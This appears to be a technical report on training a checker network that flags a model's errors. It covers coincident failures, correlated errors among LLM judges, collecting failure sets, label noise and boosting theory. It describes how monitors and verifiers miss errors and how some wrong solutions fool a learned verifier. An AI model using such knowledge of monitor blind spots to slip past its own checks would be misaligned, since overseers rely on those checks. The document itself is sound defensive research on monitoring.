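# Training a checker network on the checked model's failures

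## What it means to train a checker on another model's failures

A machine-learning model's wrong answers have the same form as its right ones, and often the same confidence. One safeguard is a *checker*, a second network that receives the same input and raises an alarm when the first network, the *checked model*, is probably wrong. A person can then take over, or the system can fall back on something simpler.

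A checker needs examples of what it should catch. The direct way to get them is to run the checked model on labelled data, keep the examples it gets wrong (the *failure set*), and train the checker with each failure counting several times as much as an ordinary example. The *upweight factor*, λ, is that multiple. Similar methods exist in robotics. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitors for perception systems, describes work by Kuhn and colleagues, whose monitor learned from a self-driving car's past disengagements to predict later ones. The checkers discussed here are what the survey calls external monitors, which a different team can build after the model is finished. With an internal monitor, the model itself learns to flag its doubtful answers, so any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole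 model.

A failure set contains only failures that somebody has already seen. The failures that matter for safety are *coincident failures*, inputs on which the checked model is wrong and the checker raises no alarm. Training on old failures might make these rarer everywhere, or only on familiar inputs and not on inputs that neither network has seen.

### A second opinion or a judge

Some checkers do the same task as the checked model, and a disagreement between the two raises an alarm. Safety engineers used this arrangement long before neural networks. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. The slat and flap control system of the Airbus A310 ran two separate programs and disconnected after a delay if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals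 turned red when two programs gave different results, so that system, like the Airbus one, didn't have to determine which program was right.

Other checkers are judges, which take the input and the checked model's output and accept or reject the output. In *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022) write the judge as a function c(x, h(x)), where x is the input and h(x) is the model's output. The function returns 1 if the pair meets the requirements and 0 if it does not. Their judge follows fixed rules. A learned judge replaces the rules with a network, which usually returns a score that is compared with a threshold to decide whether to raise an alarm. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) find that learned verifiers take little compute to query but are only as good as their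 generalisation beyond their training data.

The number of possible answers matters a great deal for a checker that raises an alarm when its answer differs from the model's. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so if both are wrong they always agree, and the checker raises no alarm. With ten classes, there are nine wrong answers. If errors were scattered evenly over them, two wrong predictors would match only one time in nine. The other eight times, the checker would raise a useful alarm even though its own answer was wrong. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) makes the same distinction between programs that fail together with different outputs and programs that fail together with identical ones.

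Assuming that wrong answers scatter evenly is optimistic, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Extra classes don't help a judge, because it only accepts or rejects.

### Error rate times miss rate

The *miss rate* is the share of the checked model's errors on which the checker raises no alarm. It gives an identity that the rest of the subject leans on:

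coincident-failure rate = error rate of the checked model × miss rate

This is the definition of a conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the two networks' errors are related. If the checked model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, a checker that misses 10% of those errors leaves 10 coincident failures, and one that misses 60% leaves 60.

The two factors can move in opposite directions. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the verifiers used to train language models, relay a result from Zhou and colleagues: one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers at first and only 17% as the model producing them got stronger. Its miss rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. By the identity, the stronger model would have to make fewer than 0.39 times as many errors before coincident failures fell at all. (Papers on verifiers often label an accepted wrong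 answer a "false positive", so their false-positive rate is the miss rate here.)

A checker's accuracy says surprisingly little about its miss rate. Suppose the 1,000 questions are yes/no and compare two checkers that work by disagreement:

| | Wrong on the checked model's 100 errors | Wrong on the other 900 inputs | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 60 | 10 | 93% | 60% | 1% |
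| Checker B | 10 | 60 | 93% | 10% | 6% |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of all inputs on which the checked model is right but the checker raises an alarm anyway. Checker B achieves its low miss rate by raising six times as many false alarms, so comparing miss rates means little unless the false-alarm rates match. A checker that raised an alarm on every input would have a miss rate of zero but be useless. A judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time in this example, yet it misses every error.

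Checker A is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses on 400 test pairs. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of about 8%, that correlation implies that if one of these models checked another, it would also be wrong on about 60% of the other's errors and so miss them.

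Choosing a checker whose errors are less correlated with the checked model's helps less than one might hope. The same experiment included small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the frontier models. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that such a checker would miss a little over 40% of the frontier models' errors and raise false alarms on nearly 30% of all inputs. It would miss fewer errors than more accurate checkers do, but few people would keep using it with so many false alarms.

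### Why errors coincide

If the two models' errors were independent, a yes/no checker with 93% accuracy would miss 7% of the checked model's errors, leaving 7 cases in the example where both models fail. Engineers once hoped for similar independence from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs.

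Eckhardt and Lee worked out what it takes for two programs to fail independently. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that fail on input x. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ(x). The chance that two fail together is the average of θ(x)², because both face the same input. If they failed independently, that chance would be the square of the average of θ(x). The difference is the variance of θ(x), so independence on average requires θ(x) to be the same for practically every input, however low the failure rates are.

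Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but they land tails together with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

That small gap grows quickly when a few inputs are much harder than the rest. Suppose 55% of networks fail on each of 100 of the 1,000 inputs, and 5% fail on each of the other 900. The average network still makes 100 errors. But two networks drawn separately from this population fail together on 32.5 inputs on average, against 10 under independence, so the miss rate is 32.5%. This can happen even if the networks share no code or data, because some inputs are harder than others. In their own hypothetical case, Eckhardt and Lee found that a voting system would need seventeen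 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-interception program without discussing the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. All 27 then ran on one million further tests. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 tests with joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

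The faults look like ordinary human mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson say that their result holds for this application and may not extend to others. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. They suggest that either some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or testing removes the mistakes unique to one program and leaves the shared ones. The second explanation is a concern for anyone who builds a checker after the checked model has already been tested.

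Checks that share a component can be even less independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on satellite data that both imported the same table of status codes. No input could have made them disagree about a code, even when the table was wrong.

Language models used as judges show the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi report, citing Kohli's experiment, that nine frontier judges provide about two effective votes. In that experiment, nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The standard formula for the effective number of votes among k judges with average correlation φ is k / (1 + (k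 − 1)φ), which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

With three possible labels instead of two, judges who are all wrong can still disagree, which makes some of their shared errors detectable. This happened on 22 of those 51 items, where the judges split between the two wrong labels and an alarm for any disagreement on the panel would have sounded. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in total and right on 290 of them.

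Kohli sorted the items by how much human annotators disagreed and found that this disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting (13.5% with finer sorting). The models' shared failures mostly have other causes, so human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to where the models will fail together. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current, but the three newer models in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues do no better, amounting to 1.41 effective votes.

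All of these systems were left to differ by chance. Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from one population, whereas a checker trained on the checked model's failures comes from a deliberately different one. If the checker has its own failure probability θ′(x), the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)θ′(x). The departure from independence is then the covariance of θ and θ′, which can be negative, unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model. This is the argument for the method, because a checker that is strong where the checked model is weak could make joint failures rarer than they would be if the two failed independently.

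Three existing methods offer ways to train a checker on another model's failures. Boosting trains predictors one after another, each with extra weight on the examples its predecessors got wrong, and combines their votes. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, collects its errors on the training data, and trains a second network with extra weight on those errors. Learning to defer trains a model jointly with a rule that decides, for each input, whether that model or another decision-maker answers. All three were designed to improve predictions, so each needs some adapting to produce a checker.

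### Reduction, concentration and displacement

Suppose the checker now catches more of the checked model's errors on the data at hand. Three things could have happened to the coincident failures.

*Reduction* means that missed failures become rarer across all the inputs met in use, at the same false-alarm rate. *Concentration* means that they become rarer on familiar inputs but stay as common on new ones, so new inputs account for a larger share of the remaining misses. *Displacement* means that they become more common on new inputs because the checker was trained on old failures. This can happen because the false-alarm rate is fixed. If the checker raises more false alarms on inputs that resemble old failures, it must raise fewer on other inputs, and it may then miss more failures there.

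The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. Of 1,000 inputs, 800 resemble the training data and 200 are new, and an ordinary checker leaves 60 coincident failures. Every checker has the same false-alarm rate. The last column shows the results if half of the 1,000 inputs were new and each checker's failure rates on familiar and new inputs stayed the same.

| | On 800 familiar inputs | On 200 new inputs | Total | Total if half the inputs are new |
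|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checker | 40 | 20 | 60 | 75 |
| Reduction on both kinds of input | 20 | 10 | 30 | 38 |
| Concentration | 10 | 20 | 30 | 56 |
| Displacement | 10 | 35 | 45 | 94 |

Concentration also lowers the total, so it counts as a reduction too as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. In the table, it reaches the same total of 30 as a checker that improved on everything. The two outcomes differ under *distribution shift*, when the inputs in use no longer resemble the training data.

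It is also not enough to check that the alarms fall on unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones not always safe, and they want monitors judged by the wrong predictions they catch. Here, that means counting coincident failures on familiar and new inputs separately, because the total depends on the mix of inputs. In the displacement row, the total falls from 60 to 45, but when the mix changes, the same checker leaves 94 coincident failures where the ordinary one would have left 75.

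## Collecting failures and removing wrong labels

The checked model's training data already has labels, but it is a poor source of failures. A large network can fit almost all of its training examples, including many that it would get wrong if it hadn't trained on them. The few it still gets wrong are not representative of its weaknesses, because they tend to have labels that contradict those of similar examples, and often those labels are wrong.

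A network can memorise the training examples it would otherwise get wrong, so a failure set drawn from the training data can miss the errors it makes on similar new examples. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of bird pictures, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, describe how networks classify most of the pictures by background and memorise the exceptions, which brings the training error down to zero. On new pictures of the rarest combination of bird and background, which makes up 1% of the data, an ordinary network was right only 61% of the time.

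### Errors on examples the model has not memorised

One remedy, used by Just Train Twice, is to stop training before the network has memorised the exceptions and collect its errors at that point. The result depends heavily on when training stops. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues report that a second model trained with the help of such errors reached 79% accuracy on the worst group if the first network stopped at exactly the right moment, and 68% if it did not stop early. To find that moment, developers need a validation set in which people have marked the rare groups, so somebody must already know which failures to look for. Early stopping also has a drawback for training a checker, because the errors come from a half-trained network and the finished model may no longer make them.

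*Cross-fitting* avoids the choice of a stopping time. Every example gets a prediction from a network that never trained on it:

1. Split the n labelled examples at random into K equal parts, called folds. Five or ten folds are common.
2. Set one fold aside and train a network on the rest, with the checked model's architecture and training recipe.
3. Run that network on the fold set aside, and record each output and whether it matches the label.
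4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has had its turn.
5. Put every mismatch into the failure set, and train the checker on all n examples with the mismatches upweighted by λ. A judge also needs the recorded outputs, because it has to learn which outputs to reject.

The first four steps are the same as in cross-validation, the usual way to estimate a model's error rate, but cross-fitting keeps each error instead of averaging them. With five folds, cross-fitting requires five training runs and no new labels. It also requires the checked model's training data and recipe, which an outside team building a checker for a finished model often lacks.

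None of the K networks is the checked model, and their errors differ from its errors partly because each network trains on only n − n/K examples, or 80% of the data with five folds. Accuracy generally improves with more data, so cross-validation typically overestimates the error of a model trained on everything, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. Some of the collected failures are therefore ones the checked model doesn't make.

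The second difference is that networks trained on different samples make different mistakes. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a strong version of this for linear regression with normally distributed noise. Once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. It estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same source. The proof does not cover neural networks, but it suggests that cross-fitting finds inputs that are hard for the training recipe, where Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) is high. It can miss faults specific to the checked model. A team can measure how much the errors overlap by running the fold networks and the checked model on a small set of new labelled examples and counting the errors they share.

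Pezeshki and colleagues' XRM is a two-fold variant that deliberately changes the errors. Each of two networks trains on a random half of the data. During training, XRM sometimes replaces an example's label with a confident wrong prediction from the network that did not train on that example. Both networks then rely more and more on the background and get more of the rare pictures wrong, which makes those pictures easy to find. Without this step, each network would classify roughly half of the rare pictures correctly, and the failure set would miss them. On four common datasets, models trained with the groups that XRM found averaged 80.4% on their worst group, compared with 80.6% for groups marked by people and 67.3% without group labels. The method suits finding neglected groups better than training a checker, because the finished model was not trained to exaggerate its mistakes.

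Failures can be collected by running the checked model on new examples, having people label them, and keeping the examples where the model's output differs from the label. These mismatches come from the checked model itself, on data it has never seen. But the number of labels needed grows as the model improves. At an error rate of 3%, collecting 1,000 failures takes about 33,000 labelled examples, and at 0.5% it takes 200,000.

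### Sampled solutions and the training of verifiers

Generative models ease this shortage because they can produce many outputs for one problem, some right and some wrong. The approach goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021), which used GPT-3 models and about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned a model, the generator, on the problems for two epochs (two passes through the data). They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a separate verifier on the roughly 750,000 labelled solutions.

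The developers stopped training the generator early because its samples became less varied with further training. Its accuracy with a single attempt kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. The verifier therefore learned from the errors of a deliberately undertrained model.

Having the verifier pick the best of 100 solutions to each test problem improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With little training data there was no gain, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the verifier fitting the correct answers before it learned more general signs of sound reasoning. These results do not give a miss rate, because the verifier only had to rank solutions to the same problem, whereas an alarm needs one threshold that works across problems. The experiment also suggests a risk of coincident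 failures, since accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) focused their labelling on those solutions. Their labellers marked each step of a solution as right, wrong or neutral. Because this is expensive, the team chose "convincing" wrong answers over obvious mistakes. These are coincident failures, solutions that the current verifier rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The team retrained the verifier several times during collection so that the selection kept up with its weaknesses. The finished dataset has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

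Human labels cost too much for a controlled comparison, so Lightman and colleagues used their large verifier to label solutions and trained smaller verifiers on those labels. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for training, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of those left, right or wrong. They estimated that this selection made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. The advantage seemed to shrink at the largest size, 200 solutions per problem, perhaps because the selected solutions were no longer diverse enough. Retraining the selecting verifier between rounds in these smaller experiments was unstable, for reasons they could not diagnose, and brought no improvement.

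The balance of correct and wrong answers also matters. Lightman and colleagues saw a problem with training a verifier that judges whole solutions on this dataset alone, because most of its answers are wrong. A verifier trained on such data can lower its training loss by rejecting almost everything.

Later work has replaced the human labellers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* needed people to find the first wrong step, but *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) finds it by binary search. For the same computing budget, this method produced 15 million labelled data points, compared with 200,000 from a brute-force version. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses neither human labellers nor an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each problem, and Qwen3-32B-Instruct judges every step by its own reasoning.

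Labelling without an answer key takes little effort and works on problems whose answers nobody knows. But if the labelling model accepts a wrong step, that step enters the training data as correct, and the checker learns to accept errors that two models have already missed. Those are the errors it most needs to catch. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on some wrong labels, which suggests that a stronger labelling model will not remove all of them.

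### Logs and deliberate searches

Logs from use supply the most important inputs because they come from the setting where the checker will work. But logs seldom contain the right answer, and failures are easy to find in them only if somebody noticed the error at the time. This biases the failure set toward errors that people notice. The bias gets worse once a checker is running, because people mostly review the outputs that raised an alarm, so the errors that the checker misses stay out of the next failure set. To find those errors, reviewers also have to check a random sample of outputs that raised no alarm, which again requires new labels.

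A deliberate search can find failures before users encounter them. Vejendla (2025), in *Teaching by Failure*, generates new problems, runs a model on them, checks the answers with a program and retrains the model on the problems it got wrong. For addition, the model began with numbers of up to three digits, and the generator moved to longer ones in later rounds. Mistakes with a single carry made up 65% of the failures in the first round and 5% in the fourth. The method scored 0.61 out of 1 for accuracy on sums longer than those in the initial training data, while adding randomly generated sums instead scored 0.09.

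That result is encouraging for failures on unfamiliar inputs, although Vejendla retrains the model itself and has no checker. Addition is also an easy case, because a program can supply the right answer to any sum. For news articles, Vejendla had to rely on a proxy, flagging long articles when the model gave the labelled category a probability below 50%. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, the model was wrong on 178. Any search also covers only the variations its designer thought of, so a generator that makes sums longer will only find failures on long sums.

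### Why failure sets fill up with wrong labels

All of these sources except the exact program depend on labels that may be wrong, and selecting failures raises the proportion of wrong labels. If a label is wrong and the model gives the true answer, the two disagree, so the example counts as a failure.

Suppose 2% of the labels in a 10,000-item dataset are wrong, and the model errs on 3% of the correctly labelled items but gives the true answer on all the others. It makes 294 real errors on the 9,800 correctly labelled items, and the 200 wrong labels make 200 correct answers look like errors. Label errors therefore account for about 40% of the 494 apparent failures, twenty times their share of the dataset.

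As the model improves, label errors make up a larger share of the failure set. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, there are only 98 real errors, and the share of label errors is 67%. At an error rate of 0.5%, it is 80%.

Upweighting with λ = 20 then raises the wrong labels' share of the weight in the training loss from 2% to 21% in the original example. Each wrong label trains the checker to raise an alarm where the checked model is right. At a fixed false-alarm rate, this can cause displacement even if the checker fits its training data perfectly.

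Cross-fitting does not keep wrong labels out of the failure set. A network that has memorised a wrong label predicts that label, so the example stays out of the set, but a network that never saw the example will probably predict something else. Pezeshki and colleagues treat an error on a held-out example as evidence that it belongs to a neglected group. They also mention CrossSplit, a method for noisy data that treats confident held-out errors as signs of a wrong label. Their method would emphasise the same examples that CrossSplit treats as possibly mislabelled, and the error alone does not show which interpretation is right.

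### A vision-language model trained on its own failures

In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) measured how bad the problem can get. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, and retrained it instead of training a checker. They automatically generated pairs of yes/no questions from existing image annotations. The two questions in each pair were about the same image and had opposite answers, such as whether a car is above a skateboard and whether it is below it. A pair counted as a failure if the model's answer to either question differed from the stored label, which happened on 22.2% of 2.5 million pairs.

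One of the two then examined 100 failures by hand. Only 45 were clear errors by the model, while 37 had wrong stored labels and 18 were ambiguous. In a sample chosen regardless of whether the model had failed, the same person disagreed with the stored labels on 16.6% of answerable pairs.

Qi and Wang filtered the failures using three language models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each judge answered each question from the image without seeing the stored label or the checked model's answer. Qi and Wang kept a pair only if a majority of the judges agreed with the stored label on both questions. They kept 33.1% of the 45,430 failures, found a conflict with the label in 57.8% and treated nearly all the rest as ambiguous.

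On the 100 hand-checked failures, the filter removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels. It kept 35 pairs, of which 30 were real model errors. These figures may overstate the filter's performance, since Qi and Wang had calibrated it on the same 100 pairs.

The filter also threw away 15 of the 45 real errors, which matters more for training a checker than for the filter's original purpose. In 12 of the 15, most of the judges contradicted a label that the human auditor had upheld. The judges were therefore wrong on pairs that the model also got wrong, so the filter tends to remove failures that several models share. A checker trained on the remaining pairs would see too few of these failures. People could recheck the rejected pairs, but here that would have meant rechecking about 30,000.

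Qi and Wang retrained the model on three sets of 12,000 pairs, each mixed with the same general training data, to measure the separate effects of filtering and of selecting failures. They tested the retrained models on filtered failures from held-out images and on 747 hand-labelled pairs drawn regardless of whether the original model had failed on them.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on held-out failures | Accuracy on unselected pairs | Correct pairs that became wrong |
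|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.0% | 87.4% | – |
| Unfiltered failures | 76.0% | 80.8% | 17.6% |
| Filtered failures | 82.8% | 92.4% | 4.9% |
| Filtered random pairs | 73.4% | 92.0% | 4.3% |

(The original model gets 10% of its own failures right because the test used a slightly different instruction from the one used to find them.)

Training on unfiltered failures made the model worse on unselected pairs, although it looked successful when judged by held-out failures alone. Accuracy fell most on negated questions about objects that were not in the picture, from 88.0% to 4.0%, because the model had learned to answer such questions from their wording. None of the five benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development revealed this.

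Selecting failures mattered much less than cleaning the labels. Training on selected failures instead of random pairs that had passed the same filter added 8.5 points on a second set of held-out failures but only 0.8 points on unselected pairs (interval −0.8 to 2.5). Part of the 8.5-point gain came from regularities in how the questions were worded. A simple classifier given only the question text, without the images, got 73.2% of the held-out failures right.

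Qi and Wang did not test a checker, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how one would have performed. Suppose the original model stays in use and a retrained copy checks it, raising an alarm whenever the two differ on either question. On unselected pairs, the copy trained on filtered failures would miss at most 26% of the original's errors and raise false alarms on about 4% of all pairs. Wrong labels would mainly add false alarms, since the copy trained on unfiltered failures would miss at most 30% of the errors but raise false alarms on about 15% of all pairs.

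With filtered random pairs, the copy would miss at most 34%, again with false alarms on about 4%. Selecting failures may therefore have a benefit that overall accuracy doesn't show. But the difference from 26% is only about seven pairs, and the random-pairs result comes from a single training run.

On photographs from a separate dataset showing one object under another, the original model answered both questions correctly 84.5% of the time, but the model trained on filtered failures did so only 26.4% of the time. As a checker, the trained model would raise a false alarm on at least 58% of these photographs. It still picked the right caption for every one, so it could recognise the arrangement, and the training had damaged only its yes/no answers.

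### What wrong labels do to boosting

Boosting, the oldest of the methods that emphasise failures, is known to put large weights on examples with wrong labels. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote F(x), whose sign is the predicted label, +1 or −1. If y is the recorded label, the product yF(x) is the *margin*. It is positive when the prediction matches the recorded label, and its absolute value is the strength of the vote. AdaBoost gives each example a weight proportional to e^(−margin), so an example with margin −3 counts about 400 times as much as one with margin +3. If an example's recorded label is wrong and the vote predicts the correct one, the margin is negative, and the example's weight grows as the vote gets stronger.

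Several later algorithms try to fix this with a gentler penalty. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that no penalty of the usual convex kind is enough. For any such penalty and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 1/2, they construct a dataset that the booster would learn perfectly without noise, but on which it gets half of the examples wrong when labels are flipped at that rate.

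The construction needs only four examples, all with true label +1, and a score α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ with two weights to learn. One example lies at (1, 0), two lie at (γ, −γ) and one lies at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. Using x₁ alone classifies all four correctly. But three of them have a small x₁, so scoring them confidently requires a large α₁, which greatly increases the penalty on the copies of (1, 0) with flipped labels. Raising α₂ instead gives a lower total penalty, because it greatly reduces the penalty on the example at (γ, 5γ) and only slightly increases the penalty on each of the two at (γ, −γ). At the minimum of the total penalty, α₂ is larger than α₁, so the two examples at (γ, −γ) get a negative score and are misclassified.

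Long and Servedio also showed that these boosters still fail when training stops early or the size of the weights is limited. The theorem concerns specially built datasets, so it does not imply failure on every noisy dataset. They noted that some boosters that build a branching program instead of a weighted vote can tolerate randomly flipped labels.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, traced the failure to the weighted vote. They kept the convex penalty and the general boosting scheme but let the algorithm build other kinds of model, such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, these models learned the best possible predictor at any noise level. A tree can treat each of the three points separately and predict that point's most common label.

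The original theorem doesn't apply directly to a neural checker either, because the checker is not a vote over two fixed features. But the way trees avoid the problem depends on each point appearing many times, mostly with the right label. In a failure set, an image usually appears only once, so a flexible network can fit its label even if the label is wrong, and a large λ pushes the network to do so.

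Other responses change the boosting algorithm. Experiments in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) supported BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex penalty so that it can stop fitting examples it keeps getting badly wrong. In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) minimise the worst-case error probability and prove bounds for finite training sets under general kinds of label noise, not only random flips.

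Agnostic boosting, a separate line of theory, assumes nothing about how the labels arise. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduced the number of examples it needs. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) then brought that number close to the theoretical minimum, with a running time that is polynomial in the number of examples when the problem's other parameters are fixed.

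These guarantees help most when label errors are scattered. If annotators consistently overlook the same kind of object, as can happen with the annotations that Qi and Wang used, a learning algorithm can't detect the errors from the labels alone, and somebody has to look at the images again.

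## Weighting the failures: boosting and Just Train Twice

Once the failure set is free of wrong labels, the builder of a checker has to choose the upweight factor λ. The oldest rule, from boosting, is to raise the weight of the failures until they make up half of the total weight.

### Schapire's three learners

The rule goes back to Schapire's *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), which answered Kearns and Valiant's open question of whether an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing on every distribution of inputs can always be turned into one that is almost never wrong. Kearns had argued against the natural approach of running the weak algorithm many times and taking a vote. If every run fails on the same hard inputs, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the vote fails on them too.

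Schapire's solution changes the data between runs:

1. Train a first learner on examples from the original distribution.
2. Train a second learner on a mixture in which the first is right exactly half of the time. To pick each example, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw examples until the first learner gets one right, and on tails, until it gets one wrong.
3. Train a third learner only on examples where the first two disagree.
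4. Answer new questions by majority vote.

If each learner has an error rate of at most ε on its own distribution, the majority vote is wrong on at most 3ε² − 2ε³ of the original inputs. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.028. Schapire then treats the three learners as one and repeats the construction, which lowers the bound to about 0.002 with nine learners.

The second step matters most. The first learner is right on half of the second learner's training examples and wrong on the other half, so copying it would give only 50% accuracy. To do better, the second learner has to find something that the first one missed.

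Suppose all three error rates are exactly 10% and there are 1,000 inputs. In the worst case for shared errors, the first two learners are both wrong on 20 inputs and disagree on another 80. The third learner gets 8 of those 80 wrong, for a total of 28 errors. A checked model and its checker resemble the first two learners, with a person or a fallback system in place of the third. Settling their disagreements still leaves the 20 shared errors.

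Schapire also faced a shortage of failures. When the first learner is very good, it takes a long time to find enough of its mistakes to train the second. His remedy was to replace the first learner's answers with deliberately wrong ones on some randomly chosen inputs while the second was training. This speeds up the algorithm and the proof still holds, but a checker trained this way would have a failure set that includes inputs the real model handles well.

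### AdaBoost's weights

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, kept all the examples and changed their weights instead. In each round, their algorithm, AdaBoost, trains a learner on the weighted examples and measures its weighted error ε. It then computes

β = ε / (1 − ε)

and multiplies the weight of every example that the learner got right by β. The failures keep their weights, and a final rescaling makes all the weights add up to one. As Kuncheva (2003) points out in *Error Bounds for Aggressive and Conservative AdaBoost*, some later versions change the weights of both the failures and the other examples before rescaling. Only the ratio between the two matters afterwards.

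With an error rate of 10%, β is 1/9, so each failure counts nine times as much as an example that the learner got right. The failures are 10% of the data but have half of the total weight after the update, so the first learner is now wrong on exactly half of the weighted data, as in Schapire's second step. In general, AdaBoost's rule sets λ = (1 − ε)/ε. The factor therefore grows as the checked model improves, to about 32 at an error rate of 3% and 199 at 0.5%. The same factor applies to any mislabeled examples left in the failure set.

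AdaBoost makes up for weak learners by combining many of them, one per round, whereas training a checker is a single round. Freund and Schapire proved that the final vote's error on the training examples is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all rounds, where ε is the weighted error of that round's learner. If ε is always 10%, each round multiplies the bound by 0.6, and ten rounds bring it below 1%. If ε is always 45%, each round multiplies the bound by only 0.995, and reaching 1% takes more than 900 rounds.

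### A bound on coincident failures

Suppose the second learner serves as a checker that works by disagreement on a yes/no task. Let ε₂ be its error rate on new examples from the half-and-half distribution. Half of those examples are errors by the checked model, and the checker gets a share m of them wrong, where m is its miss rate. On the other half the checked model is right, and the checker contradicts a share f of its answers. Therefore

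ε₂ = ½m + ½f

Because f cannot be negative, m is at most 2ε₂. Multiplying by the checked model's error rate, ε₁, gives

coincident-failure rate = ε₁m ≤ 2ε₁ε₂

If both error rates are 10%, both networks fail on at most 2% of inputs. The bound also holds with more than two possible answers, in which case some shared errors raise an alarm.

The half-and-half distribution is useful for testing as well as for training. Checkers A and B from the yes/no example earlier in this report were both 93% accurate on ordinary data, but their scores on half-and-half data are far apart:

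| | Miss rate (m) | Right answers contradicted (f) | Error on half-and-half data (ε₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 60% | 1.1% | 31% |
| Checker B | 10% | 6.7% | 8% |
| Always agrees with the model | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always contradicts the model | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows show why ε₂ needs to be well below one half. They also show that ε₂ alone doesn't determine how a checker's errors split between misses and false alarms, so a developer has to measure both.

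At ε₂ = 0.45 the bound is of little use. Such a checker does better than guessing, which is all boosting requires of a weak learner, but the bound allows it to miss 90% of the checked model's errors. With ε₁ = 0.1, coincident failures could then occur on 9% of inputs, compared with 10% without a checker, and even checker A does better than that. Assuming that ε₂ will be as low as ε₁ is also optimistic, because Freund and Schapire expect a learner's error to grow as the weights move away from the original distribution.

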